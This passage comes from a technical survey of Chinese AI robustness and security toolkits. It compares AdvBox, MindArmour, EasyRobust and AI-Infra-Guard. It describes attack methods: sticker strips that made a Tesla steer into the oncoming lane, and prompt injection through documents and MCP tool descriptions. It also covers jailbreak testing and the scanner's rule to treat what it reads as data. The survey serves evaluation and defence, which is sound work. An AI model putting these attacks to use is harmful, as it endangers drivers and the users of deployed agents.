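The middle-sized version, RVT-S*, outperforms DeiT-S, a standard transformer of similar size, on every test in the paper. Its clean accuracy is 81.9% against 79.9%, and its mCE, a measure of error on corrupted images, is 49.4 against 54.6. Under five-step PGD, its accuracy is 28.2% against 16.7%. But the PGD budget was again 1/255, a quarter of the usual one, and RVT-S* still lost almost two thirds of its correct answers. Without adversarial training, it would probably score close to zero under AutoAttack at 4/255. The design makes a model somewhat more robust to attacks and noticeably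 better on corrupted images, but it doesn't replace adversarial training.

### Discrete adversarial training

Adversarial training usually makes image models less accurate on clean images, but it can make language models more accurate. Mao, Chen and colleagues suggest in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) that this is because text consists of separate symbols. An attack on text may produce a typing error that people make, whereas an attack on pixels produces a faint pattern that no camera would record. Their method therefore turns each image into a sequence of symbols and attacks the sequence.

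The conversion uses VQGAN, an image-generating network. Its encoder turns each 8-by-8 block of pixels into a short list of numbers. Its codebook holds 16,384 standard lists, called codes, and the software replaces each block's list with the nearest code. Its decoder then draws an image from the codes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 784 codes, and the redrawn image looks nearly the same as the original.

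Each training step works as follows, where Q stands for the whole conversion from photograph to codes and back:

1. VQGAN redraws the photograph x as Q(x).
2. The classifier labels the redrawn image, and the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that image.
3. The program multiplies the gradient by α, which is 0.1 by default, and adds it to the original photograph.
4. VQGAN redraws the altered photograph, which changes some of its codes.
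5. The classifier learns from the new image with the correct label.

In symbols, the training image is

x′ = Q(x + α · ∇L(Q(x), y, θ)).

A small change in step 3 can have a large effect in step 4. In a simplified case, suppose each block has a single number and the codebook contains only 0 and 1. A block at 0.48 becomes 0, but if the attack raises it to 0.52, it becomes 1 and the decoder's output changes. For this reason, the method sets no perturbation budget. With α at 0.1, about 3.8% of the codes change, or roughly 30 of the 784. In one example, the attack changed the color of a cat's eyes. In a less successful one, an otter ended up looking more like a dog, so its original label was arguably wrong.

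The step that chooses the nearest code has no usable derivative, and tracing the gradient through the rest of VQGAN would more than triple the memory and computation. Mao and colleagues avoid both problems by applying the redrawn image's gradient directly to the original image, as if the two were identical. Training then takes 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for adversarial training with ten attack steps.

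Discrete adversarial training raised a ViT-B/16's clean accuracy from 79.91% to 81.46% and its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 19.03% to 30.15%. It also lowered the model's mCE from 54.50 to 44.65. The ViT-B/16 that Alibaba released with EasyRobust has a similar mCE, 45.59, but only 24.61% accuracy on ImageNet-A. The method also raised the average precision of a small YOLOv3 object detector on corrupted images from 18.39 to 20.55.

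Mao and colleagues ran two controls on ResNet50 that help show how much of the benefit comes from the attack. One used redrawn images with their codes unchanged, and the other replaced 3.8% of the codes at random.

| Training images for ResNet50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | mCE | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13% | 12.19% | 76.70 | 36.17% |
| Redrawn, no codes changed | 76.38% | 23.94% | 76.31 | 38.41% |
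| Redrawn, 3.8% of codes changed at random | 76.47% | 29.01% | 74.71 | 40.19% |
| Redrawn, 3.8% of codes changed by the attack | 76.52% | 30.66% | 74.16 | 41.90% |

Random changes achieve 91% of the gain under FGSM, 78% of the gain in mCE and 70% of the gain on ImageNet-R. The attack improves on random changes in every column, but most of the benefit seems to come from showing the classifier redrawn and slightly scrambled images.

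### The trade-off between attacks and natural changes

Mao and colleagues also compared their ResNet50 with public versions given ordinary adversarial training at different budgets. The scores below were all measured without an attack.

| Training of ResNet50 | Clean accuracy | mCE | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 76.70 | 36.17% | 7.38% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget of 0.01 | 75.68% | 75.33 | 35.98% | 7.47% |
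| Adversarial, L-infinity budget of 1/255 | 72.05% | 78.34 | 40.13% | 12.10% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget of 4/255 | 63.86% | 85.14 | 38.25% | 11.70% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 54.53% | 91.59 | 34.40% | 9.58% |
| Discrete adversarial | 76.52% | 74.16 | 41.90% | 10.80% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 gives a ResNet50 about 35% accuracy under AutoAttack. It also lowers accuracy on clean photographs by 12 points and makes the model clearly worse on corrupted ones. But it improves accuracy on renditions and repainted images, where texture is a poor guide, so adversarial training doesn't damage every kind of natural robustness. Training with a very small L2 budget even slightly lowers the mean corruption error (mCE).

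Discrete adversarial training avoids most of these drawbacks, but there is no sign that it provides comparable protection against attacks. Mao and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack at perturbation budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 and found an improvement over ordinary training. They didn't test at the usual budget of 4/255, and EasyRobust's non-adversarial scoreboard, where the method appears, has no AutoAttack column.

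The same conflict appears within the method when the attack gets stronger. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 increased ResNet50's accuracy under FGSM from 30.66% to 36.20%, but also raised its mCE to 77.25, which is worse than with ordinary training. The vision transformer tolerated a large α much better than ResNet50 did.

Mao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of training to how far the training images stray from ordinary ones. They compared statistics from a late layer of ResNet50 on clean and attacked images, and found a correlation of typically about 0.95 for discrete attacks, higher than for pixel attacks. A model trained on images close to real ones learns fewer patterns that don't apply to real images, though the comparison doesn't prove that this causes the higher accuracy.

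Averages can also hide a loss that matters in practice. Discrete adversarial training improved ResNet50's overall mCE but made it less accurate in fog and at low contrast. Those losses could be a good reason to reject the model for the coast guard's ship classifier. The ViT-B/16 improved on all 15 kinds of corruption.

### Tools for examining texture and attention

EasyRobust includes tools for studying why a model fails. One measures whether the model relies on shape or texture. The tester shows it images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and counts the answers that match either cue:

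shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People score 0.96 on average over 16 categories. Mao and colleagues found that ResNet50 and the vision transformer score far lower, and that discrete adversarial training raises both scores toward the human average. The practical effect is limited, at least for ResNet50, which still mislabels 89% of the images in Stylized-ImageNet after this training.

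Another tool draws maps of a transformer's attention, which show how strongly the model weights each part of an image. Averaged over 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, the ordinary transformer's attention was concentrated in the corners. After discrete adversarial training, the model also attended to the center, where the object usually is. These maps can help developers spot a classifier that relies on the background, but they don't measure robustness, because a model can attend to the right object and still mislabel it.

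The remaining tools plot the boundaries between classes and display the patterns that a convolutional network's filters respond to.

### Other tools and contests from Alibaba and Ant Group

Alibaba's researchers also used the EasyRobust repository to publish later work. GitLink lists TransAudio, an attack designed to transfer between audio models, and an adversarial training method for speech recognition. It also lists two test sets from 2023, ImageNet-E, which contains photographs with edited object attributes, and COCO-O, which tests object detectors on natural changes in the kind of image. A separate repository from Alibaba AAIG, the company's AI governance laboratory, contains Beyond ImageNet Attack, which crafts adversarial examples for black-box models outside the ImageNet domain.

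For language models and agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), Alibaba offers a commercial service instead of public code. Alibaba Cloud's AI Red Teaming connects to a customer's model and tests it with prompt injection (hiding instructions in the model's input), jailbreaks and attempts to extract private information. A quick scan takes 10 to 20 minutes and a standard scan 30 to 40. The customer receives a report with a security score, examples of attacks and recommendations. A basic model scan is in public preview, but customers need an invitation to use the full console, which also tests agents. Unlike EasyRobust, the service runs on Alibaba's servers, so customers can't inspect the tests or rerun them independently.

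In 2022, Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate, similarly announced an "industrial-grade AI security testing platform" at a conference in Shanghai, alongside the open-source release of an unrelated graph database. AntTech's *Advancing Trustworthy AI to Industrial-Scale Applications* calls the platform AntJian and describes it as covering all types of data. Ant presented it with Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. AntJian belongs with the announced products because the announcement presents only the database as open source. In July 2026, Ant Group (2026) open-sourced SingGuard-NSFA, a guardrail that protects AI agents from threats such as prompt injection but does not test their robustness.

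Ant also co-hosts the Global AI Defense Challenge, a contest between forgers and detectors. The 2025 edition had separate tasks for generating and detecting deepfake images, video and audio in identity checks, with a prize pool of more than $120,000. Business Wire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2025 Launched to Fight Bad AI* (2025), a release issued for Ant, reports over 3,200 participants in more than 2,700 teams the previous year, so most teams had only one member. Entrants could register through Tianchi, Alibaba Cloud's competition platform. The contest tests whether a detector can recognize new fakes, which is a different problem from resisting small changes within a perturbation budget, and its results can't be compared with either EasyRobust scoreboard.

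## Tencent's security laboratories and AI-Infra-Guard

Tencent has published two different kinds of AI security work. Its Keen Security Lab attacked an image model by putting stickers on a road, which made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. Its Zhuque Lab built AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner that tests language models, agents and the software around them but doesn't attack image models.

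### The Tesla experiments

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S 75. The team had already broken into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, so they could feed their own images to its neural networks and read the outputs. They needed this access to design the attacks, but two of the attacks, on the wipers and on lane recognition, also work on an unhacked car.

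The wipers switch on when a network classifies the windshield as wet from camera images. Each query to the car took at least a second, so estimating gradients from repeated queries was too slow. The team instead used particle swarm optimization, which one of Huawei's black-box attacks also uses. One run raised the network's rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with a barely visible change. In a physical version of the attack, the team displayed a computer-generated texture on a television in front of the car, and the wipers started even though the windshield was dry.

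For the lane attack, the team first tried to hide a real lane line. This worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and the team concluded that lane recognition was robust in ordinary conditions. They then tried to create a fake lane line by sticking a few small markings on the ground at an intersection. While steering itself in Autosteer mode, the car followed the markings into the oncoming lane.

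Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, replaced this trial and error with an automatic search. The team came from Keen Lab, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Pennsylvania State University, and used the same model of car. Their method has four steps:

1. The program draws a bright strip on an image from the car's camera. It uses the camera's geometry, so every strip has a known length, width and position on the real road.
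2. The car's lane detector processes the altered image.
3. The program scores the strip and uses particle swarm optimization to choose the next ones to try.
4. The team puts stickers on the road in the shape of the best strip and drives the car past them.

The score for a strip x is

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x).

V_lane adds up the detector's confidence over the pixels of the false lane, and V_perturb adds up how much the strip brightens the image. A high score therefore means that a faint marking produces a convincing lane. The search succeeded in all five scenes the team tried, including a dim garage and a dirty road. The best strips were on average 2 centimeters wide and 93 centimeters long, and only 17 steps brighter than the road on a 255-step scale.

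For the road tests, the team used white stickers 1 centimeter wide, either one 1.5 meters long or two 0.4 meters long. The detector identified a lane in both bright and dark conditions, though less clearly when the stickers lay at an angle. In the final test, the car crossed an intersection in Autosteer at just over 40 kilometers per hour. It followed the false lane, moved 5.1 meters sideways and continued in the oncoming lane.

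Jing and colleagues give no success rate over repeated drives. White stickers are also more visible than the faint strips the program had found. The team claims that drivers would hardly notice the stickers, but it supports this with photographs and did not test it on drivers. The result is still stronger evidence of a practical risk than X-Lab's T-shirt demonstration, because it involved a commercial product and its actual steering.

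### Tesla's reply and the limits of the study

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply with the 2019 research. Tesla called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also praised the team's effort but told it that the report didn't qualify for a bug bounty. When the 2021 study's team sent Tesla its results, the company confirmed that the stickers could change the car's behavior, repeated that drivers must pay attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

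Jing and colleagues argue that a driver would have too little time to react. They calculate that the car moves 5.1 meters off course in 0.918 seconds, whereas people need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. But at 40 kilometers per hour, the 0.918 seconds is right only if the car travels at 30 degrees to the road from the start. A car that turns gradually takes longer, so an alert driver might be able to correct it. Their other argument, that people pay less attention when a car steers itself, is more convincing.

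The study covers one car and one kind of lane detector, as the work-in-progress paper *WIP* points out. Sato and Chen (2021) compared four kinds in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* and found that the usual accuracy scores do not reflect how robust a detector is when it is steering a car. Testing the model alone can therefore miss failures that matter on the road, which is a good reason to include the whole system in any qualification test.

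Jing and colleagues suggest several defenses. The software could reject lane lines that are too thin or turn too sharply, check the car's position with radar and GPS, or be trained on images with false markings. Such training may bring only modest gains. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of lane detection under misleading environmental conditions, reports that training on difficult examples brought a 3.76% improvement under lighting effects.

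### No counterpart to AdvBox

Tencent doesn't appear to have released a general library of image attacks like AdvBox. Three Chinese-language web searches found none, and Tencent Zhuque Lab doesn't list one among its products. The searches didn't cover English-language pages, so a small or short-lived release may exist. Keen Lab's method isn't a substitute because it relies on reading images and results from the memory of one particular car's computer.

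### AI-Infra-Guard's development

Tencent founded Zhuque Lab in 2019 within its Security Platform Department. The lab released AI-Infra-Guard as open source in 2025. That September, the lab's *Time for an AI Health Check* described three functions: testing a language model's safeguards, finding known flaws in AI server software, and auditing the tools that agents load. The lab thanked Keen Lab and other Tencent teams for their help.

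In March 2026, version 4.0 of AI-Infra-Guard added tests of agents in conversation. Tencent's *A.I.G*, the project page, lists 14 releases from then until June 18, 2026, so the tool was under active development while AdvBox, MindArmour and EasyRobust were dormant. Tencent names DeepSeek, several banks and a dozen universities among the users, but no military body.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, explain the design. They argue that no single method can test a whole AI system, because different flaws need different evidence. A version number can prove that a server is out of date, but it says nothing about whether an agent will reveal a password. AI-Infra-Guard therefore uses a different method for each of four layers:

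| Layer | What the user enters | Method | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | Network addresses of running services | Fixed rules | Components, versions, known flaws and fixes |
| Tools and skills | Source code, a skill package or a live server's address | A language model reads the code or calls the tools | Findings with evidence, severity and fixes |
| Agents | Connection details for a working agent | A language model talks to the agent | Findings with the conversation behind each one |
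| Language models | Connection details for the model and a set of test prompts | Many attacks, with a second model as judge | Success rates and a log of every attempt |

Each report also gives an overall security score. Tencent changed how it calculates the score in version 4.1.13, from June 2026, so scores from earlier versions may not be comparable.

### Matching known flaws in server software

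The first layer looks for programs that run or manage AI models, such as Ollama and vLLM. The scanner requests web pages from each address and checks them for signs of a known program, such as its page title or icon. After identifying the program, it sends another request to find the version. It compares the version with rules such as "below 0.8.0", most of which come from public security advisories.

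The rule set in the June 2026 paper covers 75 components with 1,443 vulnerability rules. The project page gives higher figures for the same month, with over 100 components and more than 1,600 known vulnerabilities. Neither source explains the difference.

AI projects write version numbers in many ways, so the scanner converts them to a common form, but the conversion can hide flaws. The scanner treats a program labeled "latest" as newer than any numbered version, so a year-old copy that was never updated could pass every version check. It also converts the trial release 1.0.0rc1 to 1.0.0. If the developers fixed a flaw between the two, the scanner would miss it in the trial release.

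Yang and colleagues sort the findings by strength. The strongest are those the scanner confirms directly, for example by downloading an exposed configuration file and checking its contents. Matches between a program's version and an advisory are weaker. The weakest findings come from 87 rules that apply to every version of a program. If the scanner can't determine the version, it also reports every advisory for that program. This reduces the risk of missing a flaw but can produce many false alarms, so the claim of "near-zero false positives" holds at most for the stronger findings.

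Rules of this kind can't find flaws that nobody has reported yet, and there may be many. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a program that takes a known flaw in one project and looks for similar ones in others. It found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in AI software.

### Auditing tools and skills

Agents often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a language model discover and call external tools. An MCP server gives the model a plain-language description of each tool. Since the model treats this text as trusted, an attacker can hide instructions in it. The server may also have ordinary software vulnerabilities.

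If the user supplies source code, a language model audits it in three stages: it surveys the project, looks for flaws and then reviews its findings to remove false alarms. Its instructions describe ten kinds of problem in ordinary language, such as stolen credentials or a tool that impersonates another. They also describe what not to report, because language models tend to report too many flaws. The audit covers only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network.

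If the user supplies the address of a live server, the model has no access to the code, so it reads the tool descriptions, calls the tools with test inputs and examines the responses. A response that includes the contents of a database counts as evidence, but the hostile request that prompted it doesn't, because the scanner wrote it.

Skills are packages of instructions and code that users install to give an agent new abilities. The scanner never runs a skill. A quick search first marks suspicious passages, such as a command to download and run a file. A language model then compares what the skill does with what it is supposed to do. Reading a file of passwords may be normal for a configuration tool but is suspicious in a calculator. The report classifies each skill as normal, suspicious or malicious, and lists the files involved.

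The material being audited may contain instructions meant to deceive the scanner, such as an order to report no problems. Yang and colleagues tell the model to treat everything it reads as data, and the software prevents it from opening files outside the project. A more basic weakness is that AI-Infra-Guard has no login of its own, and Tencent warns users not to put it on a public network.

### Testing agents in conversation

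The third layer tests a working agent, such as a customer-service bot, through the same chat its users use. A language model first finds out what the agent can do. Four programs then test it at the same time for leaks of private data, misuse of tools, obedience to instructions hidden in documents, and access to other people's records. They start with simple requests and try harder ones only if the agent refuses. Because each message costs money, they stop testing for each kind of flaw once they find an example.

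Some of these tests give clear results. To check whether an agent follows hidden instructions, the scanner asks it to summarize a document containing an order to print a certain marker. If the marker appears in the answer, the agent has followed the order. Other results need more judgment because an agent may invent a password or a set of internal instructions, and an outside tester can't always tell these from real ones. Yang and colleagues rate the evidence for access to other people's records as the weakest, because it depends on what each user is allowed to see.

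The report includes the number of messages exchanged, which helps readers interpret a clean result, because finding nothing in 20 messages is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in 2,000.

### Testing a language model's safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets around this training. To test for jailbreaks, AI-Infra-Guard takes about 7,250 harmful requests from 16 data sets and changes their wording or form or spreads them over several messages. Some changes follow fixed rules, while a second language model writes the others. A third model judges whether the tested model answered a request it should have refused.

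The main result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful / all attempts.

The report breaks this rate down by type of harm and type of attack. Yang and colleagues call the rate comparable across models, but it is comparable only if the requests, attacks and judge stay the same. Two of the 16 data sets contain almost three quarters of the requests, so the overall rate from a run of all 16 mostly reflects how the model handled those two. Yang and colleagues don't report success rates for any model.

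### The skill scanner's test results

Only the skill scanner has published scores. To test it, Yang and colleagues released SkillTrustBench, a set of 5,520 cases chosen from 62,652 skills on public marketplaces. They ran the scanner with nine language models and kept its instructions the same. Five of the nine results show the range:

| Language model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Loose F1 |
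|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.25% | 99.74% | 6.63% | 0.9848 |
| GLM 5.1 | 97.01% | 99.74% | 7.23% | 0.9836 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.47% | 96.41% | 1.20% | 0.9792 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 98.68% | 96.15% | 3.01% | 0.9740 |
| GPT 5.5 | 92.57% | 98.97% | 18.67% | 0.9566 |

Precision is the share of flagged skills that are really risky, and recall is the share of risky skills that the scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake. Yang and colleagues don't define "loose F1", but the figures match the ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

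F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

"Loose" may mean that a verdict of either "suspicious" or "malicious" counts as a correct detection.

The scores probably don't come from all 5,520 cases, since the rates for all nine models fit a test on 556 skills, 390 risky and 166 harmless. In such a test, the scanner would have caught 389 of the risky skills with Claude Opus 4.6 and wrongly flagged 11 of the harmless ones. The result with GLM 5.1 would differ by only one false alarm, so the order of the top two means little.

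A test set in which 70% of the skills are risky also makes precision look higher than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 skills on a marketplace are risky. At the rates above, the scanner with Claude Opus 4.6 would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 656 harmless skills, so only 13% of its warnings would be right. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would catch 96 and wrongly flag about 119, so 45% would be right. Gemini, despite placing third, could therefore be the better choice for screening a whole marketplace.

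Zhuque Lab made both the scanner and the benchmark. It also improves the scanner by studying its mistakes, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test cases separate from that work. They conclude that a better language model improves detection without any change to the instructions. The scores show that the choice of model matters, but the paper doesn't compare them with any measure of the models' general ability. Yang and colleagues also didn't run any competing scanner on the benchmark, so the results can't show whether AI-Infra-Guard finds more than other tools.

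### Two meanings of robustness

Unlike a test of robust accuracy, a jailbreak test has no perturbation budget. An attacker may rewrite the whole request, and there is no agreed measure of how much the new version differs from the original. There is also no single correct answer, so the result depends on a judge that may be wrong.

An adversarial example makes a model misread its input, whereas a jailbroken model may understand the request and still answer when it should refuse. A low jailbreak success rate is therefore no evidence of high accuracy under pixel changes, or vice versa.

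The first two layers of AI-Infra-Guard scan the software around a model for security flaws. These flaws would exist even if the model never made a mistake, so the two layers don't measure robustness in either sense.

### What the scanner could tell the owner of a target-recognition model

A target-recognition model finds and labels objects such as ships or vehicles in images. If it runs on Triton Inference Server, which AI-Infra-Guard recognizes, a scan could show that the server is out of date or open to anyone on the network. If an agent calls the model through MCP, the scanner could check that connection for hidden instructions and unsafe code. It could also test whether someone can prompt the agent to misuse its tools.

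Such findings also matter for adversarial robustness. An attacker who breaks into the server may be able to copy the model and run white-box attacks on it, or replace the model's file and so have no need for adversarial examples.

But AI-Infra-Guard can't show whether the model would still recognize a ship in fog, with a pattern painted on its hull or after small changes to the pixels. None of its four layers sends altered images to a classifier or measures how often its labels are right. If the recognition model also accepts text, the jailbreak tests could check whether it refuses harmful requests, but they wouldn't test whether it can tell a warship from a ferry. A classifier with no defense against PGD could get a perfect security score from AI-Infra-Guard if it ran on an up-to-date, properly protected server.

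## How the toolkits compare with one another and with foreign libraries

AdvBox, MindArmour and EasyRobust all attack image models and are similar enough to compare feature by feature. AI-Infra-Guard tests a different kind of system and shares only their general aim of finding failures before an attacker does.

| | AdvBox (Baidu) | MindArmour (Huawei) | EasyRobust (Alibaba) | AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) |
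|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | August 2018 | March 2020 | February 2022 | 2025 |
| Last dated activity | Code change, February 2023 | Version 2.0.0, June 2023 | Code change, June 2024 | Release, June 2026 |
| Frameworks | PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, MXNet, Caffe2 | MindSpore; others for black-box attacks only | PyTorch | None needed |
| Models tested | Image classifiers; demonstrations on faces and object detectors | Image classifiers; some attacks on object detectors | Image classifiers | Language models, agents and the software around them |
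| Attacks | 6 in the paper, 10 in the manual | 15 white-box and 6 black-box in version 1.8 | PGD and AutoAttack | At least 26 ways to disguise a harmful request |
| Defenses | 6 | Adversarial training; detectors for adversarial examples | 27 training methods and model designs | None, but reports suggest fixes |
| Natural changes | Noise, blur, brightness, rotation (in Perceptron) | 15 kinds in the fuzzer | 7 test sets | None |
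| Privacy tests | None | Membership inference, model inversion | None | Attempts to make agents reveal private data |
| Main measures | Success of each attack; mean squared error in Perceptron | Accuracy, confidence, size of change, neuron coverage | Accuracy under AutoAttack; mean corruption error | Attack success rate; security score |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Open source |

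The table compares features, not quality. The three image toolkits have no test results in common. Huawei published scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Alibaba on ImageNet, and Baidu published no robust accuracy figures.

The companies also rarely mention one another's tools. In its 2025 paper, Alibaba compares EasyRobust with nine other toolkits, including CleverHans, Foolbox, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Tsinghua's ARES, but not with AdvBox or MindArmour. Yang and colleagues compare AI-Infra-Guard with nine security tools, none of them from Baidu, Huawei or Alibaba.

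### What all four leave out

None of the four toolkits documents support for radar or infrared images. A user could load an infrared picture as a gray image and run FGSM on it, but the result would be hard to interpret. An attacker who wants to fool a radar places reflectors or changes a surface, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 per pixel doesn't describe the effects of those physical changes. EasyRobust's natural test sets don't cover radar or infrared either, since they contain ordinary photographs, drawings and altered versions of them.

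Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn what actions to take by trial and error, are also missing. AI-Infra-Guard does test agents, but these are programs built around a language model.

None of the toolkits includes a procedure for testing a model outdoors with real objects, varied weather and repeated runs, although Baidu and Tencent both had experience with physical attacks. Baidu's X-Lab demonstrated its T-shirt in front of a camera, and Goodman and colleagues published the programs for that demonstration. Tencent's Keen Lab went further and drove a car past its stickers, but that work isn't part of AI-Infra-Guard.

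Other gaps in the toolkits' coverage are only partial. AdvBox's repository contains an example of poisoned training data for MNIST, according to a review by Wenink. Alibaba's researchers added an attack on audio models to the EasyRobust repository.

Radar, infrared and reinforcement learning are also absent from the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the main foreign library, though it does cover speech recognition, object tracking and malware. The library has more tools for physical attacks than any of the Chinese toolkits, including printed patches, laser beams and textures. Other functions average an attack over simulated rotation, zoom blur and changes of brightness so that it is more likely to still work when filmed by a real camera.

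### Release dates and five attacks

CleverHans appeared in October 2016, Foolbox in July 2017 and ART in April 2018. AdvBox's repository followed in August 2018. Goodman and colleagues date AdvBox to March 2018 in their paper's reference list, which would put it slightly ahead of ART, but the oldest files visible in the repository in December 2018 are from August.

The next table shows when five well-known attacks reached the libraries. "By" marks the latest possible date. AI-Infra-Guard has none of the five.

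| Attack | Paper | Early foreign library | AdvBox | MindArmour | EasyRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | December 2014 | CleverHans, October 2016 | By December 2018 | Probably March 2020 | Not listed |
| Carlini-Wagner | August 2016 | CleverHans, by June 2018 | By December 2018 | Probably March 2020 | Not listed |
| PGD | June 2017 | CleverHans, by June 2018 | January 2020 | Probably March 2020 | 2022 |
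| HopSkipJump | April 2019 | ART, probably 2019 | Not listed | Probably March 2020 | Not listed |
| AutoAttack | March 2020 | ART, probably 2020 | Not listed | One component, after version 1.8 | 2022 |

The March 2020 dates are inferred from attack counts. Huawei's notes for MindArmour 0.1 mention 13 white-box and seven black-box attacks but don't name them. MindSpore's published list for version 1.8 has 15 white-box and six black-box attacks, so most of the attacks on that list, including the four in the table, were probably already in version 0.1.

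For the older attacks, these dates mostly reflect when each company launched its toolkit. MindArmour couldn't have offered FGSM in 2016, because Huawei didn't release MindSpore until March 2020. MindArmour was close to the state of the art at launch, since it included HopSkipJump, which was then only 11 months old.

Attacks published after a toolkit's launch better show how closely its developers followed research. AdvBox never listed HopSkipJump or AutoAttack. MindArmour 1.8, released more than two years after the AutoAttack paper, still included no part of that attack. EasyRobust included AutoAttack from its first year, but Alibaba launched the toolkit two years after AutoAttack appeared.

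Foreign libraries also took time to add published attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.2.2* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the version of ART that was current in July 2018, which still had no PGD 13 months after the PGD paper. AdvBox lagged that paper by 31 months.

### AdvBox's debt to Foolbox and ART

Two libraries can look alike because one copied the other or because both follow the same papers. An acknowledgment of copying is conclusive. Without one, the best evidence of copying is a shared choice that doesn't come from the papers, such as an odd default setting.

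Baidu acknowledges in the manual that AdvBox's attack library "is based on FoolBox v1", and the design confirms it. In Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, an attack works on an "Adversarial" object and by default counts any misclassification as a success. AdvBox's adversary object holds the image and the result in a similar way and uses the same criterion.

Foolbox may also explain why AdvBox's "FGSM" can take many steps. Foolbox's version gradually increases the size of the change until the model fails. AdvBox's example sets a step size, a maximum and up to 100 steps, which looks like a variation on that search. Foolbox and Perceptron, Baidu's separate benchmark, both use mean squared error as the default distance.

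AdvBox and Foolbox even share wording in their descriptions. Foolbox's own description calls it a toolbox to create "adversarial examples that fool neural networks", and the title of the AdvBox paper ends with the same six words. The AdvBox paper also claims that the toolkit can benchmark the robustness of machine learning models, which repeats the subtitle of the Foolbox paper. This repetition may explain why the AdvBox paper makes the claim but contains no benchmark results.

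Baidu's manual also cites a folder of adversarial-example code in PaddlePaddle's model collection, so part of AdvBox may derive from earlier Chinese code.

The link to ART is less certain. AdvBox's paper lists six defenses, and five of them are in ART 0.2.2:

| Defense | ART, July 2018 | AdvBox, December 2018 | AdvBox, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spatial smoothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
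| Label smoothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermometer encoding | No | No | Yes |

The December 2018 guide from Goodman and colleagues covers the five defense methods that had separate files in ART five months earlier. ART's current documentation also includes thermometer encoding, so the two lists eventually matched on all six.

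This could be a coincidence, because several of these defenses were popular. But Ding and colleagues' AdverTorch drew on the same literature and has a different set. It includes bit squeezing, median smoothing, JPEG compression and several blur filters, but not label smoothing or Gaussian augmentation.

The most telling match is Gaussian augmentation, which both lists credit to a 2017 paper by Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues. Zantedeschi worked on ART as an intern at IBM, so Baidu had less reason than IBM to include the defense unless its developers were looking at ART. AdvBox also lets the user set the bit depth for feature squeezing when creating the model object, as ART does.

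The references, however, differ. On its package page for ART, IBM credits label smoothing to a 2016 paper by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, whereas Goodman and colleagues credit it to the paper that introduced feature squeezing, so whoever wrote Baidu's list didn't simply copy IBM's citations. Baidu's developers most likely used ART as a guide to which defenses to include, but that doesn't prove they copied its code.

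### Borrowing in the other three tools

MindArmour's code has fewer visible links to foreign libraries. The header of MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* (2019) lists only Huawei as copyright holder, and the comments cite research papers. Some class names match those in foreign libraries, such as FastGradientMethod in ART and CarliniWagnerL2Attack in AdverTorch, but they are weak evidence of copying because they describe the attacks.

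Mistakes are better evidence, because a developer who copies working code doesn't normally introduce new ones. MindArmour's PGD handles L2 budgets incorrectly. It should keep the total L2 distance within the budget, but it only limits the change to each pixel. With the default settings of five steps of length 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, the total distance can reach 0.5, two thirds over the budget. The default L-infinity version doesn't have this problem.

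Another mistake affects the attack that should randomly transform the image at each step. The routine that MindArmour's basic iterative attack uses checks for the transformation setting among the file's global variables, but the setting belongs to the attack object, so the check always fails and the routine never transforms the image. Unless the random-transformation attack overrides this routine, it does the same as the ordinary iterative attack. Both mistakes suggest that Huawei wrote this part of the code itself, working from the papers.

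By contrast, Huawei most likely translated Auto-PGD, the component of AutoAttack that it added later, into MindSpore from the PyTorch code that Croce and Hein released. Both versions use variable names like "reduced_last_check" and contain an odd line that compares an array of zeros with itself to produce a row of "true" values. Huawei's version also uses the settings from Croce and Hein's paper, such as a first step of twice the budget, but anyone could have taken those from the paper.

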